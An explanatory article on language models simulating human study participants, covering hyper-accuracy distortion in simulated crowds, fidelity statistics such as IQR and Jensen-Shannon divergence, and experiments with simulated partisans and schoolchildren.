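# Simulated human participants who know too much or reason too well

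## How a language model is made to answer as a person

A simulated participant is a person in a study, class or survey whose answers a language model writes. Researchers use them to rerun classic experiments and to try out new ones before they pay human subjects. *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (Lin, 2024) describes proposals in psychology, social science and design to replace human subjects with models altogether, and a company that advertises user research "without the users". Lin considers replacement a mistake but simulation a useful supplement.

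A recurring problem in this work is that the simulated people know too much or reason too well. Simulated crowds agree on the exact melting point of aluminium, and a simulated five-year-old does long division. Real people make mistakes, and those mistakes are often what the researcher wanted to study. Researchers disagree about where the excess knowledge and reasoning ability come from, and their disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of how a model is made to answer as a person.

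### Predicting the next word

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that range from a single character to a whole word. Given any stretch of text, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. Training adjusts the model so that these probabilities fit billions of words that people wrote. To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats, a process called sampling. Because the draws are random, the same opening yields different continuations on different runs, so a researcher can collect a hundred answers to one question from a single model. The program can also adjust the probabilities before it draws, to make likely answers likelier and rare ones rarer. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, left the probabilities unchanged when they sampled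 answers for their simulations of classic human-subject experiments.

A model that has had only this training is a base model. It continues documents of any kind, whether or not the continuation is true or useful. Post-training then turns a base model into an assistant such as ChatGPT. In the usual method, as Lin describes it, the model first learns from a curated set of instructions paired with responses. People then rank alternative responses, and further training moves the model towards the kind they prefer. Accuracy is one of the qualities they prefer, which may matter to anyone who later wants inaccurate answers from the model.

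A language model's predictions depend on the text that comes before them, and using that text to narrow the predictions is called conditioning. A persona is the person or character a researcher wants answers from, and a persona prompt is the text that describes them. The prompt can be pages of biography or just a few words. Aher and colleagues mostly used a title and a surname. They took 100 surnames from each of five racial groups in United States census data and paired each surname with "Mr." and with "Ms.", which made 1,000 participants.

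Changing the names of the simulated people changed the model's answers. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. With the largest model that Aher and colleagues tried on the game, simulated men accepted a $2 offer from a woman about 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted the same offer from a man about 20% of the time. Studies of people have found conflicting results on such differences between the sexes, so this result shows that names affect the model's answers but leaves open whether they affect people's answers in the same way.

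### What Ms. Olson answered

Asking a model a question is different from asking it what somebody answered. Garden-path sentences illustrate this. They are grammatical but look ungrammatical because an early phrase is easy to misread. An example is "While the student read the notes that were long and boring blew off the ..." Most readers first take the notes to be what the student read, and then find that "blew" has no subject. A comma after "read" prevents the misreading.

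Aher and colleagues give two prompts for this sentence. The first, a classification prompt that they included only for contrast and did not run, explains what a garden-path sentence is, gives a couple of labelled examples, and stops where the label for the new sentence should come. A model that correctly answers "garden path" shows that it knows some linguistics. The prompt they ran says that a Ms. Olson had to indicate whether the sentence was grammatical or ungrammatical, and stops just before her answer. The model therefore has to predict how a reader responded. If Ms. Olson reads like most people, the best prediction is "ungrammatical", even though the sentence is grammatical.

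When only two verdicts are possible, their shares can be calculated from the model's probabilities without sampling. Suppose the model gives "ungrammatical" a probability of 0.57, "grammatical" 0.38, and words that make no sense as a verdict the remaining 0.05. Dividing each verdict's probability by their sum, 0.95, gives 60% and 40%, the shares that the simulated Ms. Olson's verdicts would approach over many samples. Aher and colleagues call the sum the validity rate. They reworded their prompts until it was close to 1 before looking at the verdicts, so that they could not choose, even by accident, the wording that gave the result they hoped for.

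Researchers had each of five OpenAI models simulate 1,000 named participants judging whether sentences were grammatical. The test used 24 published garden-path sentences and the same sentences with the comma restored. The two smallest models mostly judged both versions ungrammatical. The largest model consistently judged the garden-path versions ungrammatical more often than the versions with the comma. The researchers also tested new sentences of their own, in case the model had seen the published ones in training. The comparison with people is loose, because the human figures record how often readers went on misunderstanding a sentence, not how often they called it ungrammatical. The experiment supports the claim that simulated readers have trouble with the same sentences as real readers, but it is weaker evidence on whether they have trouble as often.

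### Matching the wrong answers

A simulation is faithful when, over many simulated participants, each answer, right or wrong, appears in the same proportion as it does among the real people. This property is called distributional fidelity. Aher and colleagues call any systematic departure from it a "distortion".

A simulation succeeds when its answers match the proportions found among real people, so a single correct answer can't show that it has succeeded. A long run of correct answers can't either, unless real people are always correct as well. If 30 people in 100 know a fact and all 100 of their simulated counterparts state it, every answer is correct but the simulation has misrepresented 70 people. The wrong answers also have to resemble people's actual mistakes, which cluster around particular misreadings and half-remembered figures. A model that replaced the 70 extra correct answers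 with random nonsense would get the number of errors right but their content wrong.

Simulated answers can also match the population's totals when the wrong people have the knowledge, for instance if the simulated children know the distance to the moon and the simulated physicists do not. So fidelity has to hold for each kind of person described in the prompt. Aher and colleagues asked GPT-4, a post-trained OpenAI model released in 2023, for a short story about a five-year-old named Alice who thinks about going to the moon, including her estimates of the distance and the travelling time. Alice has overheard that the moon is about 238,900 miles away, supposes a speed of 60 miles an hour, and works out that the trip would take 3,982 hours, or 166 days. Her figures for the hours and days are both correct to the nearest whole number. Competence leakage is when a simulated person shows knowledge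 or skill that their description rules out. Aher and colleagues offer this single story as an anecdote, but the leakage in it is recognisable without statistics.

For larger samples researchers do need statistics, and two come up repeatedly.

The **interquartile range (IQR)** of a set of numerical answers is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Suppose five real people guess the number of bones in an adult body at 100, 150, 206, 250 and 300. The 25th percentile is 150 and the 75th is 250, so the IQR is 100. Five simulated people answer 180, 206, 206, 206 and 206. Both percentiles are 206, so the IQR is zero, which means that at least the middle half of the answers are identical. The median in both groups is 206, the true value, so a researcher who compared only medians would see a perfect match. Real crowds vary in much the same way as the five real people. When Francis Galton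 collected 787 guesses at the weight of an ox for a 1907 paper, the median was only 9 pounds off, but the IQR was 74 pounds. The IQR should be read together with the median, because it is also zero when a crowd agrees on one wrong number.

**Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD).** For answers that fall into categories, this measures how far two distributions differ, and zero means that they are the same. Call the real shares P, the simulated shares Q, and the average of the two M. Then

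JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

where each sum runs over the possible answers. Suppose real readers split evenly between "grammatical" and "ungrammatical", and every simulated reader gives the correct verdict, "grammatical". Then P is (0.5, 0.5), Q is (1, 0) and M is (0.75, 0.25). The sum for the real readers comes to 0.208 and the sum for the simulated ones to 0.415, and half of each gives a JSD of 0.311. Had the simulated readers split 60 to 40, it would have been about 0.007. Two distributions with no answer in common score 1, the maximum. Some researchers take natural logarithms, which lowers the maximum to about 0.69, or report the square root, so figures from different studies are not always on the same scale. JSD also ignores distance: it treats a guess of 207 bones and a guess of 900 as equally different from 206. That makes it a poor choice for raw numerical estimates.

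### Turing's deliberate mistakes

The idea that a machine has to make mistakes to pass as a person is older than language models. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. He considers the objection that the interrogator could identify the machine by setting a few sums, because its "deadly accuracy" would give it away. He replies that a machine built for the game would not try to get the sums right, but would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". He adds that a mechanical fault would probably show in an unsuitable choice of mistake, so the errors have to be of the right kind.

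In an earlier passage of Turing's paper, an interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after a pause of about 30 seconds, receives the answer 105621. The correct total is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, so it is unclear from the text whether he planted it, though it is just the kind of mistake his later remark calls for.

Turing also came close to distributional fidelity in an example of one machine imitating another. A differential analyser computes with continuous physical quantities, and its results vary slightly. When asked for the value of pi, a digital computer imitating one could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. Turing chose these probabilities himself, but a language model's probabilities come from its training and prompt.

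In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) prompted models to play a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang, and gave them news from after their training had ended. Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of five-minute games with this persona and 36% without it. Their verdicts were among the most accurate when they cited a witness's lack of knowledge, which suggests that a model has to "feign ignorance", as the researchers put it, to pass.

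A model can pass this test by playing one young introvert convincingly enough to fool an interrogator, but to simulate a study it must produce a whole sample of people who differ from one another as real people do.

### Two accounts of the persona

On the predictor account, a model only continues text as its training data suggests, and it has no character beyond the personas it produces. Lin holds a version of this view. Lin argues that a language model has no opinions and no intention to communicate, and that typing "Mao Zedong was" into one only asks it to compute which words are likely to come next, given the texts it learned from. Without post-training, Lin expects, models trained only on English or only on simplified Chinese would complete the sentence quite differently, and neither completion would be anybody's belief. On this account, a persona prompt gives the model evidence about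 what kind of text it is continuing. Where the prompt leaves something open, the model predicts whatever text is most common in that context, which may well come from people better informed than the persona. Alice's arithmetic is then what an adult would write in a story about a clever child, and the story had already called her "precocious" before she began to count.

On the underlying-agent account, one capable agent plays all the personas and brings its own knowledge and habits to each. The persona prompt gives it a part to perform. When Alice does division, the agent is doing it under her name, and it would have had to fake her ignorance, much as Turing's machine had to fake its errors. Competence leakage occurs where the agent fails to stay in character or never tries to. The account requires a body of knowledge and a set of dispositions that belong to none of the personas and stay fixed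 as the personas change. It does not require that the agent be conscious or resemble a person.

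## Simulated crowds that give the exact answer

Aher and colleagues use the term hyper-accuracy distortion for simulated people giving correct answers far more often, and with far less spread, than real people do. In their simulations of the Ultimatum Game, garden-path sentences and Stanley Milgram's study of obedience to authority, the largest model came closer to real people than the smaller ones did. But when the researchers simulated people estimating numbers, the most capable models unexpectedly did badly, because most of the simulated people gave the exact numbers.

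The experiment concerns the wisdom of crowds, in which the average or median estimate of a group is often closer to the truth than the estimates of most of its members. The guesses at the weight of Galton's ox are the classic example. The effect depends on overestimates and underestimates offsetting each other.

### Ten questions and 1,500 names

The human answers came from an earlier study, *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues, 2013). The researchers asked 52 people 32 general-knowledge questions and had them rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 6. For most questions, the estimates fitted a lognormal distribution, with most answers towards the low end and a long tail of a few very large ones. The researchers illustrate this with estimates of the melting point of aluminium, which is 660 degrees Celsius. Only a confidence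 rating of 6 was a useful sign of accuracy, and even then one answer in five was bad or very bad.

Aher and colleagues chose five of these questions whose answers were agreed and would not change over time. They wrote five more, about human ribs, the melting point of gold, the speed of light, piano keys and the chromosomes of a dog. The new questions guard against a model having read the 2013 study in training, but it could still have read the answers, which are in any encyclopaedia.

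For participants, they reused their 500 surnames and added the title Mx. to Mr. and Ms., which made 1,500 people. The prompt says, for example, that Ms. Huang must answer a question without consulting any outside source, make her best guess if she is unsure, and write her answer as an integer. It then gives the question, followed by "Ms. Huang's answer (integer):" and an opening bracket, and the model fills in the answer. They asked for an integer because the models had written whole sentences in pilot runs. With this instruction, the larger models produced usable answers at least 98% of the time.

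The prompt doesn't mention Ms. Huang's education. It rules out looking up the answer and allows guessing, so an accurate simulation of 1,500 such people should include many who do not know the melting point of aluminium.

### What the crowds answered

Aher and colleagues numbered OpenAI's models from LM-1 to LM-8 in order of price. LM-4, LM-5 and LM-6 are successive versions of one large model, sold as text-davinci-001, 002 and 003. LM-7 was the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and LM-8 is GPT-4. They also ran the original davinci, a base model. The table gives the median estimate for the five questions that real people had answered, with the interquartile range in brackets.

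| Question (true answer) | People | davinci | LM-4 | LM-5 | LM-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult human (206) | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (0) | 206 (180) | 206 (0) |
| Melting point of aluminium, °C (660) | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) | 660 (0) | 660 (0) |
| 100 °C in degrees Fahrenheit (212) | 200 (195) | 100 (132) | 38 (4) | 212 (0) | 212 (0) |
| Earth days in a year on Mars (687) | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 365 (254) | 366 (322) | 687 (0) |
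| Speed of sound in air, m/s (343) | 333 (884) | 348 (365) | 343 (2) | 340 (2) | 343 (0) |

When asked for the melting point of aluminium, people gave a median answer of 240 degrees, with an interquartile range (IQR) of 532 degrees. LM-6's simulated participants gave a median of 660 degrees with an IQR of zero, so at least half of the 1,500 gave the exact answer. LM-6 also had an exact median and an IQR of zero on the other nine questions, including the speed of light (299,792,458 metres per second). ChatGPT showed the same pattern on all ten questions. GPT-4's IQRs were all zero too, but its medians for the speeds of sound (340) and light (300,000,000) were rounder.

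The small models were inaccurate, but they still did not simulate people well. LM-3's median was between 4 and 8 on all ten questions, including those about piano keys and the speed of light.

LM-4's crowd answered that 100 degrees Celsius is 38 degrees Fahrenheit. Since 100 degrees Fahrenheit is about 38 degrees Celsius, the model seems to have converted in the wrong direction. On the Mars question, LM-4 and LM-5 gave medians of 365 and 366, the length of a year on Earth, and the median of the real people was also 365. LM-5's IQR was 322, exactly the difference between 365 and the correct answer of 687, which would fit a crowd divided between people who gave Earth's year and people who knew the right answer. LM-5's result on this question is the closest match to real people in the table, with a median one day from the human one and an IQR of 322 against 376.

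LM-5's crowd also agreed on a wrong number. A dog has 78 chromosomes, and LM-5's median answer was 38, with an IQR of zero.

The base model davinci, which lacked the later models' additional training, did not simulate people faithfully either. Its estimates spread more widely than people's on bones, aluminium and Mars, and its IQR on bones was more than three times the human one. Its spread was narrower than people's on Fahrenheit and the speed of sound. Its medians were closer to the truth than people's on aluminium and sound but further away on the other three questions. On Fahrenheit, its median was 100, the number given in the question.

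The base model, davinci, could evidently produce the exact speed of light, but did so for only some of its simulated people. Its median answer was 438,431 and its IQR was 299,792,159. The IQR would have this value if the lower quartile were 299 and the upper quartile were the exact speed, 299,792,458. In that case, about a quarter or more of its participants gave the exact speed.

### Why an exact crowd has no wisdom to study

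A short piece of algebra shows what a crowd loses when its members agree. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the estimates, x̄ their mean and t the true value. Each person's error has two parts:

xᵢ − t = (xᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ − t).

Square both sides and average over the crowd. The right-hand side then includes a cross term, which contains the average of (xᵢ − x̄). That average is zero, because deviations from a mean cancel. What remains, after rearranging, is

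(x̄ − t)² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − t)² − (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)².

The crowd's squared error equals the mean squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. The American social scientist Scott Page calls this the Diversity Prediction Theorem.

Suppose five people guess that an adult has 100, 150, 190, 250 and 300 bones. The true number is 206, so their errors are −106, −56, −16, 44 and 94, and the mean squared error is 5,080. The mean guess is 198, which is 8 bones out, compared with about 71 for a typical guess (the square root of 5,080). The variance of the guesses is 5,016, which equals the mean squared error minus the square of 8.

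In a crowd where everyone answers 206, all three terms are zero. The crowd is right, but there were no individual errors for the averaging to remove, so a researcher who wants to know how much a group gains by pooling its estimates learns nothing from it. If everyone in a crowd gives 38 for the chromosomes of a dog, each member's squared error is 1,600, the variance is zero, and the crowd's squared error is 1,600 as well. Asking more of them doesn't help. (The identity holds for the mean. Medians, which Aher and colleagues report, do not obey it exactly, but in a unanimous crowd the two are the same.)

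The philosopher Igor Douven argues in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) that because the identity's three terms cannot vary independently, it can't support the claim that making a crowd more diverse makes it more accurate. He cites forecasting data in which crowds with more spread had larger errors. Adding spread alone wouldn't repair a simulated crowd either. Suppose a program subtracts 100 from half of the exact answers about bones and adds 100 to the other half. The mean squared individual error and the variance both become 10,000 and the mean stays at 206, so the crowd now appears to have a great deal of wisdom, even though nobody in it has made a mistake that a person would make.

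This problem also affects research on how people influence one another. In a second experiment, Moussaïd and colleagues showed each of 59 participants another person's estimate and confidence and let them revise their own. Participants kept their first answer 53% of the time and otherwise usually moved part of the way towards the other person's. Influence was strongest when the two estimates differed by a moderate amount, and people with similar estimates tended to keep their own and grow more confident. In LM-6's crowd, most pairs of participants would start with the same number, so researchers would have little influence to observe.

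### The alignment conjecture

Aher and colleagues suspected that the cause was alignment, by which they mean the part of post-training that makes a model follow instructions and answer truthfully. A model that has learned to give true answers may keep giving them when asked to predict what Ms. Huang would say. To test this, they compared davinci with its three successors, which "presumably involved increasing amounts of alignment", and added ChatGPT and GPT-4. The later models showed more of the distortion, which is consistent with the conjecture.

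The argument is weakest at the word "presumably," because OpenAI had not published how it trained these models. Outsiders could not tell how much alignment training each had received or what else had changed between models. A newer model may also have been trained on more text or learned more from it, and either would make it more accurate. Aher and colleagues acknowledge that the details were unavailable and say only that the distortion "may be due to" alignment.

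A simple version of the conjecture doesn't explain some of the results. The IQR for bones rose from 0 in LM-4 to 180 in LM-5, the later model. On the Fahrenheit question, the IQR fell from 132 in davinci to 4 in LM-4, while the median moved away from the truth, from 100 to 38. If post-training caused this, it made the crowd more uniform but not better informed. Researchers have since run a cleaner test, comparing a base model with a post-trained version of the same model and changing nothing else.

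The practical worry remains whatever the cause. Aher and colleagues give the example of a science tutoring program designed as if every student knew the melting point of aluminium.

### Simulated partisans who do make mistakes

Simulated crowds do not always give the exact answer. Republicans and Democrats in the United States tend to give different estimates of politically charged quantities, such as the unemployment rate under a particular president. In a 2019 experiment with 1,120 partisans, Joshua Becker and colleagues showed people the average estimate of others in their own party and let them revise their answers. Both parties' estimates moved closer to the truth.

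Chuang, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, repeated this with simulated partisans. Each group had 35 members of one party, and each member saw the average estimate of four others. The members answered eight factual questions three times, and the researchers ran the procedure 12 times. One of the two models was gpt-3.5-turbo, the ChatGPT model whose crowd had been exact on all ten of the earlier questions.

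This time the model made mistakes, and some were biased in the same direction as people's. The best results came from detailed personas, such as a 67-year-old retired teacher from Portland who strongly supports the Democrats, and a prompt that asked directly for a number. Over the three rounds, the groups' average error fell by 7.59% of the true value, and the gap between the parties was 5.23%, in the same direction as people's. Among real people, the error fell by 33.16% and the gap was 33.35%, so the simulated groups improved less than a quarter as much and showed about a sixth of the bias. None of the simulated estimates counted as extreme, compared with 8.37% of people's.

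The result depended on the prompt. With chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the detailed personas' error fell by only 1.08%, and the gap between the parties shrank to 3.37%. When the persona was only "a typical Democrat" or "a typical Republican", the partisan gap was reversed, at −22.2% with the written reasoning and −24.91% without it. The other model, the open model Vicuna-33B, showed no clear improvement over the rounds with any of the prompts.

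Chuang and colleagues also trained the ChatGPT model further on real people's answers to four of the questions. On those questions, the partisan gap went from −26.68% to 28.53%, and error, which had risen 7.27% over the rounds, now fell 21.59%. They also found some improvement on the four questions they had held back, but warn that such training risks overfitting, in which a model learns the particular answers instead of how people arrive at them.

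Several things could explain why one model was exact about aluminium and wrong about politics. The simulated partisans had biographies, while Ms. Huang had only a name. Political questions also invite biased answers, unlike a question about the number of ribs, and statistics such as the unemployment rate appear in print with different values for different years. No experiment has yet tested these explanations separately. Chuang and colleagues used a sampling setting that favours likely answers, which should have narrowed the spread, so random sampling does not explain the difference.

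### Crowds of models on questions they cannot look up

Other researchers have studied crowds of models as a way to get accurate estimates, so they don't ask the models to imitate anyone. Their work is still useful here because it shows what a model's estimates look like when the model has no answer to recall.

In *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, Brenne and Meske (2026) chose eight tasks with this in mind. Five were Fermi problems, which require a rough estimate of a large, uncertain quantity, and three used historical financial data with the identifying details removed. The researchers gave the tasks to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 960 prompts. Combining repeated answers, from one model or several, cut the average percentage error by up to 37 points, which can only happen if the individual answers differ. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), models estimated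 the number of plastic disks in a glass jar from photographs, with true values from 38 to 589. Averaging 12 estimates that groups of models agreed on after discussion gave a much smaller error than averaging 36 individual estimates, and human groups show the same pattern.

So models of 2025 and 2026 still produce crowds with errors to average out, provided that they can't answer the question from memory. Douven's study shows how much that condition matters. He asked 15 models for the probability that each of 254 statements was true, based on questions from Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. Some of the events happened before a model's training cutoff, so it might have read the outcome. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70% of the questions settled before its cutoff and 44% of those settled after it. On the original set of 208 questions, a crowd of five small models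 had a scoring penalty 35.8% higher than a crowd of ten models run by the large AI companies. On 94 questions settled after every model's cutoff, the small models' penalty was 8.9% higher.

The penalty is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement proved true and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. On the 94 clean questions the average of the 15 models scored 0.313, worse than always saying 50%. Weighting the models according to their past answers brought the score down to 0.241. The people betting on Manifold did much better than the models. Even when Douven used the market's price on the date each model's training ended, the models' scores were on average 1.95 times the market's.

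In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, by contrast, 12 models forecast 31 events in a three-month tournament, and their accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 people. The events had not yet happened, so the models could not have read the outcomes. But with only 31 questions, the study could have missed a sizeable difference.

All the answers in Aher and colleagues' experiment were in print long before anyone trained the models. The distortion they found may therefore be strongest on the questions researchers like to use, which have a settled answer to check the crowd against.

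*Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025) found that different models tend to get the same questions wrong, much more than different people do. Majority voting raised accuracy from 0.55 to 0.611 for people and from 0.61 to 0.652 for models. It also made some biases worse. For example, only a minority of the models showed a gender-related bias individually, but their combined answer was significantly biased. A researcher who replaces one model with several may therefore get less variety than the number of models suggests. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) argues that sampling many answers works well in mathematics and code, where a program can check each one. Without such a check, the selection has to rely on signals such as agreement, and models can agree on something false.

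### Newer models

Nobody appears to have rerun the ten questions on models from 2025 or 2026 and published the results. The nearest evidence comes from other tasks.

One is verbal fluency, in which people have a minute to produce as many words as they can that begin with a given letter. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025), since extended to newer models, reports a human average of 16.89 correct words. The prompt included the number of words the simulated person had produced. Even so, 12 of the 45 combinations of model and settings produced significantly more words than people did, while the other 33 stayed within 10% of the human average. OpenAI's o3 missed the human count by 35 words on average, and Claude 4.6 Opus by about 4. GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, had the largest error, at 57 words, which is evidence against errors growing steadily as models improve.

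*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) applies the term hyper-accuracy distortion to simulations of how ordinary computer users handle passwords, warnings and personal data. GPT-4.1 simulated these users less well than the much smaller GPT-4.1-Nano, and GPT-5 did no better when it reasoned at length before answering. The paper suggests that larger models give idealised, overly rational responses that vary too little. This use of the term is looser, because an attitude to privacy has no correct answer for a simulated person to know too exactly.

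Simulated responses also vary less than human ones on questions that have no right answer. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) compares the two across four collections of surveys and experiments. In one collection, the standard deviation of the simulated responses was typically about half that of the human ones (a median ratio of 0.49), and for 28 outcomes the model gave every simulated participant the same response. Depending on the collection, simulated participants used fewer of the response options than people did on between 75% and 99% of the questions. Knowledge of the right answer can't explain these results. At least part of the uniformity in LM-6's crowd may therefore come from a general tendency of models to give one typical response, which on the aluminium question is also the correct one, 660.

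## Simulated pupils who get the questions right

Ms. Huang's prompt gave only a title and a surname, so a model could treat her as someone who knows the melting point of aluminium. A prompt that describes a ten-year-old is more restrictive, because the age alone rules out a good deal of knowledge. Schools also collect children's answers to particular questions, so researchers can compare simulated pupils with real ones question by question. Test designers and makers of tutoring programs want simulated pupils because trying out new material on real children is slow and expensive.

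### A reading test for ten-year-olds

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared simulated pupils with 2,359 Norwegian children in grades 4 to 6, aged 8 to 11. Each child read as many texts as they could in one school session, usually about seven, and together the children gave 71,789 answers to 750 questions. Of these questions, 362 were multiple choice and 344 were true or false. The other 44 required a child to tick every correct box and no incorrect one. Most questions required the reader to find something in the text, which takes reading skill and little outside knowledge.

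The researchers divided the 80 school classes into two halves. Children in one half answered 68.7% of their questions correctly, and children in the other half 66.1%. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the two halves' score distributions was 0.006, which indicates how much two groups of real children differ.

For each of the 1,198 children in the first half, Balog and Bakken simulated a pupil who answered the same questions. In each prompt, they told the model to simulate a 5th-grade student in Norway, gave it the text and one question, and asked for an answer "as a typical 10-11 year old student would". They added that the student might not always answer correctly.

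The simulated pupils almost always answered correctly. Their average score ranged from 95.6% with the open model Mixtral-8x22B to 98.5% with Gemini-3.7-Flash, with GPT-5.4 at 97.4%. Prompts written entirely in Norwegian, which the researchers tried with two of the six models, lowered the scores by only 0.3 percentage points. The simulated scores were bunched near the top of the scale, and their JSD from the children's scores was between 0.634 and 0.773. A program that guessed at random got only 37.8% right, but its JSD was lower, at 0.518, because its scores varied widely and more of them overlapped with the children's. Every model's average score was still slightly closer to the children's average than the random program's was.

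The word "typical" may be part of the problem. If 70% of children answer a true-or-false question correctly, the typical answer is the correct one, and a simulator that always gave the typical answer would get nearly every such question right. All 1,198 simulated pupils also shared one description, so nothing in the prompt would make some of them weak readers and others strong. The sampling setting explains little, because although it made likely answers somewhat likelier, it would have raised a 70% chance of a correct answer to only about 77% on a question with two options. To score 96% or more, the models must have assigned nearly all of the probability to the correct answers before that setting was applied.

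### Taking the text away

Balog and Bakken then tried limiting what the model could remember, without asking it to read badly. Working memory is the small store that holds information while a person reasons with it. By one well-known estimate, adults can hold about four items, and children of ten or eleven can hold the same number or fewer. A child who has to combine facts from different parts of a text may have forgotten one of them by the time the question comes.

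Balog and Bakken's program imposes this limit in two stages. In the encoding stage, the model reads the text and writes down a fixed number of facts from it in its own words, and the program then deletes the text. In the execution stage, the model answers the question from those facts alone, again as a typical 10-11 year old. With single-pass reading, the model keeps four facts and doesn't see the question until the text has been deleted. With targeted scanning, it sees the question first and keeps the two facts that seem most relevant to it. The researchers took these limits from psychology and did not tune them to the children's scores.

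The table gives the JSD between simulated and real scores, where lower is better. It also gives the correlation between how often real and simulated pupils got each question right, where 1 would mean the two rise and fall together perfectly.

| Model | JSD, prompt only | JSD, single-pass | JSD, scanning | Correlation, prompt only | Correlation, single-pass | Correlation, scanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
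| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.679 | 0.093 | 0.475 | 0.241 | 0.301 | 0.455 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.634 | 0.170 | 0.467 | 0.326 | 0.377 | 0.417 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.646 | 0.122 | 0.418 | 0.315 | 0.355 | 0.415 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.732 | 0.188 | 0.618 | 0.255 | 0.224 | 0.397 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.713 | 0.086 | 0.470 | 0.290 | 0.304 | 0.454 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 0.773 | 0.120 | 0.668 | 0.246 | 0.236 | 0.285 |
| Random guessing | 0.518 | | | 0.409 | | |
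| Other half of the children | 0.006 | | | 0.895 | | |

Single-pass reading brought every model's scores much closer to the children's. With Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, the average came within 3.1 percentage points of the real one, compared with 28.5 points before. GPT-5.4's average was still 12.9 points off. But the simulated pupils struggled with different questions from the children. The correlation between simulated and real question difficulty stayed far below the 0.895 found between two halves of the children, and with GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.7-Flash it was lower than with the prompt alone.

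Targeted scanning improved the correlation for every model but left the average score at least 22 points off. The improved correlations were still modest. Random guessing gave a correlation of 0.409, probably because guessing fails most often on the tick-box questions, which the children also found hardest. Scanning gave a higher correlation than guessing for four of the six models, by at most 0.046.

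Balog and Bakken also ran three control experiments on Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite. In one, they told the models that the pupil was a below-average reader who got about two out of three questions right and made realistic mistakes on the harder ones. Llama's average barely changed. Gemini's average came within 7.3 points of the children's, and its correlation with real difficulty rose to 0.340, higher than with single-pass reading.

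Another control changed correct answers to wrong ones at random until the average matched the children's. The JSDs, 0.102 for Llama and 0.093 for Gemini, were almost as good as those from the limited memory, though the errors were unrelated to the questions' difficulty. The distribution of scores can therefore look nearly right even when the mistakes are unlike the children's. In the last control, the program kept four facts at random from twelve that the model had picked as important. This worked about as well as keeping the four most important, so the improvement comes mainly from limiting how much the simulated pupil remembers.

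Balog and Bakken acknowledge that their simulated children choose facts well and record them accurately, whereas a real child may miss the point or misremember. The model can also use its general command of language to rule out wrong options. Balog and Bakken claim only that limiting the available information brings the results closer to real pupils', and the experiments support this more strongly for scores than for individual questions.

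The simulated pupils in this design get answers wrong because the model no longer has the text, so the design doesn't test whether a model can avoid using information it has. It also helps little when the excess ability comes from training, because a program can't remove long division from GPT-5.4 the way it can delete a story from a prompt.

### The competence paradox

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call this difficulty the competence paradox in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*. Developers train a model to be broadly capable and to correct itself, and researchers then ask it to behave like someone who understands only part of a subject. Yuan and colleagues argue that a model cannot "unknow" a method it has learned, so expert knowledge shapes what it writes even when it plays a beginner. The paper is theoretical and includes no experiments.

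Even if a model can't unknow what it knows, it doesn't follow that it can't imitate a pupil who knows less. A teacher can't forget how to subtract either, but she can predict a particular pupil's wrong answer if she knows how that pupil goes wrong. This reading fits the proposals of Yuan and colleagues, who mostly ask researchers to describe the pupil's errors exactly.

*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) describes Raphael, a simulated third-grader from a system for training teachers. Raphael doesn't know about borrowing, and in every column he subtracts the smaller digit from the larger. For 325 − 74 he gets 351, when the answer is 251. The same rule gives 376 for 402 − 178, when the answer is 224, but it gives the right answer for 325 − 112, because no column needs borrowing. A teacher who sees 351 and 376 can work out what Raphael is doing, which she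 could not do from two random wrong answers.

Yuan and colleagues set three requirements for a believable pupil, which Raphael's case illustrates. First, he must apply the misconception wherever it is relevant. Second, his mistakes and explanations must follow from it and stay consistent across similar problems and throughout a conversation. Third, he must otherwise perform at his normal level, with no expert shortcuts or random failures. Random errors could give Raphael the right overall score, as they did for the Norwegian pupils, while breaking all three requirements.

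Whether a misconception persists matters most when teachers practise on simulated pupils. If a simulated pupil masters a difficult idea after one simple hint, the teacher may conclude that simple hints work. Yuan and colleagues call such a simulator a "pedagogical placebo".

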